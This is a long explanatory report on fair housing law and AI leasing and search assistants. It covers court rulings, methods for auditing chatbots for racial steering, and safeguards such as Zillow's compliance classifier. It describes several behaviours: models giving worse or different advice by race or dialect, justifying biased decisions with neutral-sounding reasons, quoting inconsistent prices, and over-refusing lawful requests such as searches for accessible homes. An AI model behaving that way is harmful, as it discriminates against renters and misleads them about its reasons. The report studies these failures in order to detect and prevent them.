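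According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the leasing staff did not explain the rejection to her and sent her to the screening company. Eight months after the rejection, she learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there later withdrew. Mikhail did not move in until June 2017, ten days after a state civil rights commission held a hearing on her complaint.

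Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center also sued CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, which made CrimSAFE and later renamed itself SafeRent. They argued that rejecting people over criminal records disproportionately excludes Black and Hispanic renters. After a ten-day trial, the judge ruled in July 2023 that CoreLogic had not made housing unavailable, because the landlord had decided which records mattered and whom to reject.

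In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in February but changed the reasoning. The Fair Housing Act doesn't exempt any class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable. But a plaintiff has to prove that the company's conduct directly caused the harm, not just that the harm was foreseeable. WinnResidential's decisions came between CoreLogic's tool and Mikhail's rejection, because WinnResidential chose which types of offense to search for, how far back to search, and which employees could read the full report.

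Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from using old records or charges without a conviction. The court replied that federal law allows screening companies to report such records within limits, and that making them available does not by itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

### What the rulings mean for a vendor that only advises

The SafeRent and CoreLogic rulings point in different directions, but they concern tools that divided control differently.

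| | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the criteria | SafeRent wrote the formula; the landlord chose a minimum score | The landlord chose the offenses and the years to search |
| What the landlord could check | Not how the score was calculated | The full record, unless it hid this from its own staff |
| Basis of the ruling | The plaintiffs' allegations | Evidence from a full trial |
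| Result for the vendor | The case continued, then settled | Not liable under the Fair Housing Act |

Both products could report a result such as "decline", so calling a result a recommendation makes little difference. A vendor is safer if the landlord really chooses the criteria, can see the reasons and makes its own decision. An assistant that ranks enquiries with the vendor's secret formula looks more like the SafeRent Score, while one that applies the landlord's rules looks more like CrimSAFE, unless those rules are vendor defaults that the landlord never changed.

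A leasing assistant also differs from both tools because it talks to the renter. A screening report goes to a landlord, who can ignore it. If an assistant tells a renter that she won't qualify and she gives up, the reply harms her without any decision by the landlord. The Second Circuit's reasoning might therefore protect the vendor of a leasing assistant less than it protected CoreLogic, though no appeals court appears to have ruled on this.

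The Second Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. State law can also be broader. Massachusetts forbids helping someone else discriminate, and Kelley let the state discrimination claims against SafeRent continue on that basis.

Some vendors of leasing software, such as LetHub in *Can an AI Leasing Bot Get You Sued for Fair Housing?* (2026), tell landlords that the property manager is liable and the vendor is not. The warning is useful to landlords, but the claim that vendors are not liable is wrong as a general rule. Plaintiffs sued the vendor PERQ alongside Harbor, and the Second Circuit has now said that the Fair Housing Act excludes no class of defendant.

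The appeals court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center could not sue, because a group can't create an injury for itself by spending money to investigate and oppose a company. The court distinguished the case from *Havens Realty* (1982), a steering case in which a landlord's false information had interfered with a group's counseling of home-seekers. A group that wants to sue over an assistant's replies may now have to show that the replies disrupted services it was already providing.

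### Requests for accommodation

The Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people, which means changing a rule or service when someone needs the change to have an equal opportunity to use a home. The Second Circuit considers a request reasonable if it has a modest cost and does not impose an undue hardship or substantial burden on the housing provider.

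For example, a building that bans pets may have to admit an assistance animal. In an example from HUD's regulations, a landlord must let a blind applicant keep her guide dog. A leasing assistant that is given only the pet policy could break the law by answering "Sorry, no dogs." A search assistant could also show her only pet-friendly buildings, leaving out many homes where she has a right to live.

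Standard procedures can also fail disabled people whose situations they don't cover. When Arroyo asked CoreLogic for her son's file, its staff told her she needed a power of attorney from him, which he could not legally give because of his injury. A court had already made her his conservator, with authority to act for him, but the company's written procedures did not mention conservators. About two months later, its legal department agreed to accept her court certificate if the copy showed the official seal.

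She lost that part of the case as well. The copies she sent never showed the seal, and the Second Circuit found it reasonable to require one. It also overturned the trial court's award to her under a consumer reporting law. But the court acknowledged that a long enough delay can sometimes amount to refusing an accommodation. An assistant that keeps asking someone for the same form when they can't sign it could cause that kind of delay.

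Multifamily Dive advises landlords to give disabled renters the same quality of result in the same conversation rather than refer them to a human. That is good advice for questions such as whether the entrance has steps, but an exception to a rule often needs approval from someone with the authority to grant it. Passing the request to that person quickly is much better than refusing it automatically. The assistant should not ask for a diagnosis. It should record the request and its date, tell the renter who will answer and when, and continue with the tour and application in the meantime.

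### Replies in other languages

Leasing assistants could be very helpful to renters who speak little English. A small leasing office may have nobody who speaks Vietnamese, but a language model can usually reply in Vietnamese immediately.

The federal Act does not make language a protected characteristic, although some states do. But language is closely linked to national origin, so a landlord who gives worse service to people who write in Spanish may be discriminating on that basis. An assistant could do this without refusing anyone. For instance, it might answer an English message with three apartments and a choice of tour times, but answer the same message in Spanish with one apartment and a link to an English application form.

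Mistranslation can also turn renters away. If an assistant turns "we accept vouchers after an inspection" into "we accept vouchers only in inspected buildings", the renter may conclude that this building doesn't accept them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a leasing assistant's replies across languages, so it is unclear how common such errors are.

### Whether uniform replies are fairer

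The industry's main argument is that software treats everyone the same. LetHub recommends an assistant that gives every prospective renter the same information, path and speed of reply. The argument is serious because human staff often treat renters differently, as HUD's paired tests showed. Human agents refuse vouchers too. In August 2026, the Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights' *Fulton Grace Realty Settles in Landmark Source of Income Discrimination Case* (2026) announced a settlement with a Chicago brokerage over voucher discrimination.

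An assistant also keeps a transcript, while a renter usually has no proof when an employee brushes them off over the phone. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that advocacy groups are already asking leasing chatbots about vouchers, screening criteria and availability.

An assistant that answers every renter immediately and in the same words may still apply an unfair rule. The complaint about Harbor's assistant was that it allegedly treated all voucher holders alike. Uniformity guards against disparate treatment by a prejudiced employee, but not against disparate impact. For disabled renters, it can itself be a violation, because the law requires exceptions.

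WinnResidential restricted its on-site employees' discretion by hiding the full CrimSAFE reports from them. Its executives sensibly worried that leasing commissions would influence employees' decisions. But as a result, the employee who dealt with Arroyo saw only that a record existed, and could not have known that it was a minor charge without a conviction.

Newer assistants may also treat renters inconsistently. A language model can word each reply differently, and in Lo's ranking test one model suggested cheaper homes to renters who mentioned a voucher. Prices can also vary between a chatbot and a website. Forney, in *Despite unclear accountability rules, housing providers implement AI leasing agents*, checked a building run by the management company Bozzuto several times in March 2026. Its chatbot, which appears to run on EliseAI's software, quoted lower prices for a one-bedroom than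 the building's website did. Bozzuto did not answer when asked which price it would honor. There is no sign that the difference depended on who was asking, but a renter using the chatbot could see a different price for the same apartment than one using the website.

No published study appears to compare leasing assistants with human staff at the same buildings, so the claim that the assistants discriminate less is unproven. But they are easier to correct once someone finds a problem. A landlord with hundreds of leasing employees has to retrain all of them and hope they comply, while it can correct an assistant's reply about housing vouchers at every building in a day.

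## How to test an assistant's conversations for steering

Paired tests can reveal steering, and they are easier to run on software than on human agents because a tester can send the same message hundreds of times and save every reply in full. The harder parts are deciding how the assistant should learn who the user is and keeping two conversations comparable once the assistant starts asking questions.

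### A procedure for one test

Suppose a fair housing group wants to know whether a search assistant steers Black home-seekers in Chicago. It could proceed like this:

1. Choose the system. Record the product, the date, any version number, and whether web search and memory are on. Pick the main comparison and the main outcome now, before anyone has read a reply.
2. Write matched profiles. Each one has a budget, a number of bedrooms, a workplace and a preference or two. Fifty different profiles are better than one profile repeated fifty times, because one profile may have quirks.
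3. Choose at least two identity cues and add them to requests that are otherwise the same word for word.
4. Plan several turns. Write the opening message, a fact sheet for answering the assistant's questions, and a closing question such as "Which area should I visit first?"
5. Run both halves of each pair within minutes of each other, since listings change. Start a new session every time, clear the memory unless memory is the cue, and repeat each conversation.
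6. Code the outcomes without knowing which user received which reply.
7. Analyze the results according to the plan from step 1.
8. Retest whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or the search filters. Keep some profiles secret so that developers can't tune the assistant to the test.

### Choosing the identity cue

No cue is both realistic and easy to control.

| Cue | Example | Advantage | Problem |
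| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated race | "I'm a Black mother of two" | The model can hardly miss it | Few people write this |
| Name | A message signed "Keisha" | Enquiry forms usually ask for one | It suggests class as well as race |
| Dialect | African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | Everyone writes in some style | It changes the request itself |
| Location | "I live in Kingsessing now" | It comes up naturally in a housing search | It can affect the commute, a good reason for different advice |
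| Stored memory | Earlier chats on the same account | Many assistants now remember users | Old chats also contain unrelated topics |

Names are the oldest cue for race in bias tests. Economists used them to test employers long before language models existed, and Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, applied the method to GPT-4. They put 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people into 42 requests for advice and sent each combination 100 times. They avoided stating race because, when they did, GPT-4 often refused to answer or ignored the rest of the request. Names associated with Black women got the worst results overall.

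In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 how much to offer a named seller for a house. The offers showed a racial gap only when the prompt described the house and its location, and in some replies GPT-4 assumed that a white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood. When the prompt also gave Zillow's price, the offers became nearly identical. Testers should therefore include some vague requests, because a test in which every renter gives exact figures may miss the conversations where a model relies most on stereotypes.

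*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) examined whether test results change with the cue used to indicate a user's race or gender. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the right answer did not depend on either trait. The requests indicated the user's identity through a name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation or an explicit label.

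In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one cue to users' race showed Black users doing better than white users while another showed them doing worse. A test with only one cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. A result from one cue is therefore weak evidence of what the others would show. These figures don't mean that a third of published audits are wrong, because the majority isn't necessarily right and, with millions of prompts, even tiny differences count as reversals.

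Part of the reason is that models often fail to infer race from indirect cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time from an explicit label, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the time from a name, 9.7 percent from dialect and less than 2 percent from an earlier conversation. If a test with names finds almost nothing, as Lo's did, the model may not have inferred race from the names.

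Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. One of the three models, OLMo-2, never identified AAVE speakers as Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that models refused Black users more often when the users stated their race, while writing in dialect reduced refusals to almost zero.

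The Chicago group should use stated race to find out whether the assistant can steer at all, and should also test a cue that the product's real users supply. For a leasing assistant, that cue is probably a name, and for a general chatbot it is increasingly stored memory. The group should report results for each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because an average could hide opposite effects.

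Some protected characteristics also change what a user needs. A wheelchair user should get different homes from someone who can climb stairs. To account for this, the tester can request step-free homes in both messages and mention the wheelchair in only one. When comparing renters with and without vouchers, the tester should give both the same maximum rent and disregard differences that come from the voucher program's rules.

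### Conversations of several turns

Most housing audits have judged a model by its first list of places. A real search continues past that list, and an assistant might start to steer only after it learns about someone's children or job.

*FairMT-Bench* (2024) used scripted conversations and found that the share of biased answers generally rose with each turn. But the scripted user messages did not respond to the model's answers, and some of the scripts pushed the model toward bias. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to write each follow-up in response to the last reply. It tested six models on 240 stereotypes and found no steady rise in bias across turns. Bias sometimes first appeared late in a conversation, or disappeared and then returned.

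The share of conversations with at least one biased reply kept growing through the tenth turn, but it would have grown even if the risk per reply had stayed constant. A constant 5 percent risk, for example, would affect 40 percent of ten-turn conversations. Hida and colleagues also looked for replies that endorsed stereotypes, not for differences in the treatment of two users. Their results are a good reason to test longer conversations, but they don't show how often housing assistants steer.

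Testers who need hundreds of long conversations will want a model to play the user. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for real ones. But when Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, six of the seven wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, while real users wrote about 150. The simulated users also volunteered more about themselves and were easier to please, so a test that relies on them may make an assistant look better than it is.

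*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for fair housing. People tried to complete online shopping tasks with a customer service assistant, which succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the older AAVE group had only 22 people. A test with one standard simulated user would have missed this gap. Simulated users also predicted the results of AAVE speakers less accurately than those of the white group.

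The choice of simulator also matters. In a separate test by Seshadri and colleagues, the same assistant succeeded 67 percent of the time with one simulator and 76 percent with another. But in *TurnFlow* (2026), switching the simulator's model changed success rates by at most four percentage points. A likely reason is that fixed rules determined what the simulated user did next, and the language model only interpreted the replies and wrote the messages.

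A housing test could copy that design. Rules and the fact sheet would determine what the user reveals and when, and a model would only put it into words. The tester should not give that model the user's race, because simulators can produce stereotyped versions of minority users, as *SAGE* (2025) warns. Ordinary code can insert the cue afterwards. Real people, including AAVE speakers, should then repeat some of the conversations.

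Two matched conversations will still diverge. If the assistant asks only the Black user about her income, her next message has to differ from the white user's. The tester shouldn't discard such pairs, since the extra question may itself be discriminatory. It helps to report the first reply separately from the whole conversation, because at that point the users' messages differ only in the cue.

### What to record besides the places

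HUD's testers found that human agents seldom turned anyone away but mentioned fewer homes to minority testers. An assistant could also mention fewer homes to minority users while naming the same neighborhoods to everyone, so the tester should record the number of homes as well as the neighborhoods.

| Outcome | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Options | How many areas or homes the reply offers, and how many are available |
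| Questions | Which ones come before any home, especially about income or children |
| Warnings | Mentions of crime, competition or the risk of rejection |
| Refusals | Lawful requests that the assistant declines or answers only in part |
| Tone | Hedges such as "you might consider", and encouragement |
| Facts | Whether the rent, fees or deposit for the same home change with the user |
| Follow-up | Whether the assistant offers more help or sends a later message |
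| Tours | The number of slots, the earliest date, and whether the user must phone |

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) sent three models requests across nine kinds of task, varying only the user's Chilean first and last names. The names affected the models' vocabulary, how confident their advice was and what it covered, most consistently in advice about employment. Abeliuk and colleagues also advise choosing the measures in advance, since a tester who tries enough of them will eventually find a difference.

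### Using a model to code the replies

Ordinary code can count the homes and tour slots an assistant offers, but assessing its tone and warnings takes judgment. Testers often use a second model, called a model judge, for this. The judge should see the replies without the user's name or race, so that its own biases don't affect its assessments.

Judges given the same instructions can still disagree. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three model judges and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118. Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for human coders is about 0.6. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when an outcome is rare. If two coders each label a random 5 percent of replies as discouraging, they will still agree on about 90.5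 percent of all replies.

To validate a judge, people code a random sample of replies from each group without knowing which group each reply came from. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with 15 outputs per condition. A steering test needs far more, because a sample that small might contain only one or two discouraging replies. At least two people should code each reply, since some are hard for anyone to code. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts that models coded alike, but only 60 percent on texts that the models coded differently. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should read the reply.

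The human codes give two figures, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses to correct a judge's results. Sensitivity is the share of truly discouraging replies that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. The standard correction is:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and it flags 20 percent of replies to Black users and 14 percent of replies to white users. Correcting for the judge's errors gives rates of 20 and 12 percent, which widens the gap from six points to eight.

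Suppose the judge also tends to flag harmless descriptions of mostly Black neighborhoods, so that its specificity is only 90 percent for replies to Black users. The corrected rate for Black users falls to about 14 percent, and most of the gap disappears. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about the same problem in comparisons between models, where one correction may not suit both models. Testers should check the judge's error rates separately for each group of users.

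### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose 30 percent of the areas that an assistant suggests to white users have weak schools, compared with 35 percent for Black users. The usual formula for the number of independent recommendations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,370.

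But the five areas in one reply aren't independent, because a model that names one North Side neighborhood will probably name another. If the correlation within a reply is 0.2, the tester has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, which gives about 2,470 recommendations, or 494 replies, per group.

| Rates to tell apart | Independent recommendations per group | With five per reply | Replies per group |
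| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 40% | 350 | 640 | 127 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,370 | 2,470 | 494 |
| 30% and 32.5% | 5,390 | 9,700 | 1,940 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. The correlation between areas in the same reply matters almost as much. If all five areas in a reply always had the same kind of schools, each reply would count as a single recommendation, and the test in the middle row would need 1,370 replies. A small pilot can estimate the correlation before the full test.

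The formula also treats the replies as independent, which fails if a few profiles supply all of them. Using the same profiles for both groups helps, because a profile that attracts suggestions of places with weak schools does so in both groups. Fifty profiles with ten repeats each would be a sensible way to reach about 500 replies. The analysis should compare the two groups within each profile and treat profiles, not replies, as the independent observations.

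Getting 988 single replies from a bare model would cost about $6 at the rate Lo paid, which was $57 for 9,945 calls. Running 988 conversations on a live website could take weeks.

### Many comparisons, and tests that find nothing

A test with three racial groups, four cities and several outcomes involves dozens of comparisons. If there are no real differences, 36 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level have an 84 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

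The strictest remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which would roughly double the number of replies the Chicago group needs, to just over 1,000 per group. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. The tester lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5 percent divided by the number of comparisons, the second with twice that limit, the third with three times it, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit passes, along with all the smaller ones. With ten comparisons and p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and six above 0.2, the first three pass, while only the first would pass under the strictest remedy.

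A test that finds no steering may have been too small to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) handled this problem unusually well in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage. The five models they tested judged applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran then used two methods that housing testers could copy.

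One way to check the analysis is to plant a known bias in the data. In one study, the analysis recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50, but it was unreliable for very small differences. A housing tester could copy the replies to Black users, replace a few good areas with bad ones, and check that the analysis detects the change.

The other was equivalence testing, in which the tester decides beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty of the size they were looking for, but they couldn't in lending or triage. Without such a limit, a company can't fairly present "no significant difference" as proof that its assistant treats people equally.

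In one part of their audit, an apparent racial gap shrank from 0.32 points to 0.01 once they accounted for the two groups having received different applications. When one prompt contained the same application under four different names, the models almost always identified the prompt as a bias test and ranked the four equally, so each housing conversation should contain only one user.

### A bare model or a live product

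A tester can send requests straight to a model through its programming interface, or use the same website or app as a renter.

Lo prefers to test the bare model for research because a live product combines too many steps. If the product omits a cheap apartment, an outsider can't tell whether the search missed it or the model excluded it, and the listings may have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. But home-seekers use products, and the instructions, filters and memory that a product adds can remove steering or introduce it.

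To find out whether renters are being harmed, testers should start with the live product. Testing the model on its own can then help find the cause. If the product steers and the model alone does not, the cause is probably the company's instructions or search. A company that runs the test itself can use a frozen copy of its listings so that they don't change between runs.

A tester who books tours through a live leasing assistant takes slots from real renters, so it is better to record the times offered and stop before booking.

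### Whether a tester can sue

A test can persuade a company or a regulator without a lawsuit. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of her own. The leading case for testers is *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). An apartment owner near Richmond, Virginia, allegedly told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, four times that no apartments were available, while telling white testers that some were.

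The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a tester in Coleman's position has standing, even if she never wanted an apartment and expected a lie. Section 3604(d) forbids telling "any person" because of race that a home is unavailable when it is available, so the false answer was the injury. The white tester had been told the truth and could not sue on this basis. Coleman filed her own tester claim too late under the 180-day limit then in force, which has since been extended to two years.

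This reasoning fits a leasing assistant that falsely tells a Black tester that nothing is available. It fits a search assistant less well, because an assistant that lists five suburbs has not claimed that homes elsewhere are unavailable. The Court also accepted that steering can injure people by keeping their neighborhood segregated, but anyone suing over that injury would have to show that they lived close enough to be affected.

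Organizations now have a harder time than individual testers establishing standing to sue, as the CoreLogic ruling showed. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Michigan, applied this to a Detroit group that had tested housing for older people. In *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living, LLC*, it sent the case back so that the group could try to show harm to its core activities, such as counseling. The Fifth Circuit had already ordered the dismissal of a Louisiana group's case in 2023, after years of tests at one apartment complex. A group can reduce the risk of dismissal by having the tester who received the false answer sue in her own name.

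*Havens* involved people who made their own enquiries, so it doesn't settle whether someone who tests with software can sue. Software is not a "person" with a right to truthful information, but the tester running it could argue that the assistant gave them false information and that the script was only a tool. That argument seems stronger if the tester uses their own identity and reads the replies than if a script poses as 500 invented renters overnight. The safest plan is to find the problem with software and confirm it with human testers. Even if the person running the software can't sue, the automated results could support a case brought by a real renter or a state attorney general.

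Testers also risk breaking websites' terms of service, many of which forbid fake accounts and automated access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that researchers who planned to test job sites with fictitious accounts would not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law merely by breaking the sites' terms. A company might still close testers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Testers should get legal advice before they start, and companies that want outside scrutiny could give written permission for good-faith tests.

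### What companies should log

An outside tester can show that two users got different answers, but usually needs the company's records to find out why. For each conversation, the company should keep:

- the date, the model version and the instructions it received;
- the user's messages and anything the assistant drew from a profile, memory or location;
- the search it sent to the database, including default filters;
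- the homes that came back, their order, and the ones the user saw;
- the reply, along with any earlier draft that a guardrail (a component that checks or changes text) blocked or altered;
- refusals, tours offered, transfers to staff, and the ads that were eligible and shown.

The list of homes the search returned is particularly useful for locating a failure. If a suitable apartment is missing from the list, the search or its filters failed. If the apartment is on the list but the user never saw it, the problem is in the ranking or the reply.

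The company doesn't need to record anyone's race for this kind of audit, because testers already know which cue they used. Real users' conversations contain names, disabilities and family details, so auditors should work mainly with test accounts and see other users' records only with identifying details removed. The company should keep the logs for at least two years, since a renter has that long to sue under federal law. It should also keep old versions of its instructions and filters working, so an auditor can rerun a disputed conversation on the system that produced it.

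## Safeguards and how well they work

Companies can try to prevent steering at eight points, from when a home-seeker's message arrives to long after the assistant's release. Few have published figures on how well their safeguards work, and the most detailed figures, from Zillow, date from 2024.

### Removing identity cues and stored profiles

A company can start by withholding the user's identity from the model. Its software can delete a name or a stated race from the message and turn off stored memory for housing requests. The word "Black" can't change which areas a model picks if that model never receives it.

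Telling the model to ignore the word is much less effective. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and compared each answer with the model's "blinded" answer, given when the prompt mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in logits, a logarithmic scale of odds. A shift of 1.34 logits multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about four.

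| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the models' average preference for particular groups. But every instruction moved individual answers further from those the models gave when race was hidden, so people could still get a different decision because the prompt mentioned their race.

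Giving the model an answer from a second copy of itself that had never received the person's race or gender worked much better. Both models usually adopted that answer, and their preferences between groups were no longer statistically significant. This method takes extra computing and makes the user wait longer. The company's own software should delete the person's race and gender. When Christian and Mazor let the models consult a copy themselves, they did so in at most 35 percent of cases, and up to a third of GPT-4.1's requests still contained gendered pronouns.

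Deleting explicit demographic details misses indirect cues. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took names off résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. That was enough to bias the models' hiring decisions. Housing requests contain similar clues. A request for homes near an African Methodist Episcopal church suggests the user's race, but it is also a real requirement, and software can't delete the clue without deleting the requirement.

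Karvonen and Marks also tried removing information about race and gender from the model's internal processing. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the directions in which those numbers differ between Black and white people and between men and women, then moved every case to the midpoint along each direction. The remaining gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, and the model lost little general ability. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't do this because it can't access the model's internals. Nobody appears to have tried the method on housing advice.

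Switching off memory costs the user some convenience. She has to repeat her budget in every new chat, and perhaps her disability too.

### Instructions in the prompt

Almost any company can add a paragraph about fair housing to the hidden instructions that its assistant receives with every message. This costs almost nothing and gets the assistant to refuse many blatantly discriminatory requests. But an instruction to refuse anything that mentions a protected class also blocks lawful requests, as Zillow found with requests for accessible homes.

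Instructions also become less reliable as prompts become more realistic. Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions on hiring decisions. With short, simple prompts, the models showed little bias. They then added details such as the employer's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even with the same instructions.

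These gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so they don't predict which groups a housing assistant would favor. But a housing assistant's prompt is also full of detail, including listings, company rules and earlier messages, so an instruction that works in a short test could easily fail in the finished product.

Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this. In the hiring tests, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. Samad and colleagues found that asking a model to work out the buyer's priorities first had results that varied with the buyer's race and the city.

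### Phrase lists

A phrase list blocks any message that contains certain words. Unlike a language model, it gives the same result every time, which makes it suitable for slurs and other extreme language.

A list of blocked phrases ignores context. In Zillow's example, adding "Indian" to stop requests for Indian neighborhoods would also block searches in Indian Wells, California, or near the National Museum of the American Indian. Zillow considered "do not accept Section 8" a safer entry, but a renter with a voucher might use those words to ask which buildings to avoid, and the list would block her too. A company therefore has to keep its list short, so the list misses most violations.

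### How Zillow built its classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case compliant and non-compliant. It can take context into account, and a small one is fast enough to check every message. To train one, Bagalkotkar and colleagues at Zillow built FairHome, the set of about 75,000 labeled examples:

1. They collected real estate queries from search engines and from people using Zillow's earlier ChatGPT plugin. Most of these were lawful.
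2. To get violations, they asked legal experts for examples and for a list of discriminatory phrases. A language model then worked those phrases into ordinary queries.
3. A language model answered a sample of the queries in the role of a real estate company's chatbot.
4. People labeled the answers to non-compliant queries sentence by sentence, because a long answer might contain only one bad sentence. For the other answers, a model proposed labels and a human expert checked them.
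5. Software multiplied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them into another language and back, and swapping words or letters.

Three people labeled the first 100 examples together and then divided up the rest, so most human labels reflect only one person's judgment on questions that lawyers can disagree about.

The team used these examples to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, and compared it with a phrase list and several general models on 100 queries. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were violations, and recall is the share of violations that the system flagged.

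| System | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase list | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Zillow's classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The classifier did best, but the test was very small. Every reported recall figure is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that 50 of the 100 queries were violations and that the classifier caught 42 of them. With so few violations, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 0.71 to 0.92. Its precision was perfect, but if only 50 queries were lawful, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

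The test also covered only queries, so it doesn't show how well the classifier checks an assistant's replies. And people who want to avoid certain neighbors may use subtler phrases than those on a lawyer's list.

### What the scores mean for a million messages

Suppose an assistant receives a million messages and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are violations. If the classifier's recall is 84 percent, it catches 8,400 violations and misses 1,600. The number of lawful messages it flags depends on the false-alarm rate, which the test can't determine precisely.

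| Assumed false-alarm rate | Lawful messages flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 990 | 89% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 46% |
| 6% | 59,400 | 12% |

Even at a rate of 1 percent, more than half the alarms are false, because lawful messages are much more common than violations. The company can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it will miss more violations.

The classifier will probably raise more false alarms for users who mention a wheelchair, a church or their children than for other users. How much this hurts them depends on what happens after an alarm, which Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* (2024) leaves to the developers who use the classifier. A wrongly flagged user loses much less if the assistant answers the lawful part of the request than if it refuses outright.

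### Fine-tuning a model to answer lawfully

Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on examples of the behavior a company wants. Madani and colleagues, several of them from Zillow, did this in 2024 with Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. They used GPT-4o to write the examples and, after removing near-duplicates, had 16,610 general real estate questions with answers, 7,162 replies to non-compliant queries and 1,716 longer conversations. The replies to non-compliant queries followed the four-step rule behind the borderline examples above: refuse toxic queries, and otherwise explain the problem, answer lawfully and refer the user elsewhere if necessary.

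The researchers then compared the tuned model with others on 60 conversations that Zillow's legal team had written to provoke violations, and on 239 sets of questions from first-time buyers. GPT-4o picked the better reply in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

| Tuned model against | Safety: won / tied / lost | Helpfulness: won / tied / lost |
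| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 48% / 45% / 7% | 13% / 48% / 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% / 26% / 2% | 29% / 52% / 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, before tuning | 85% / 15% / 0% | 54% / 31% / 15% |

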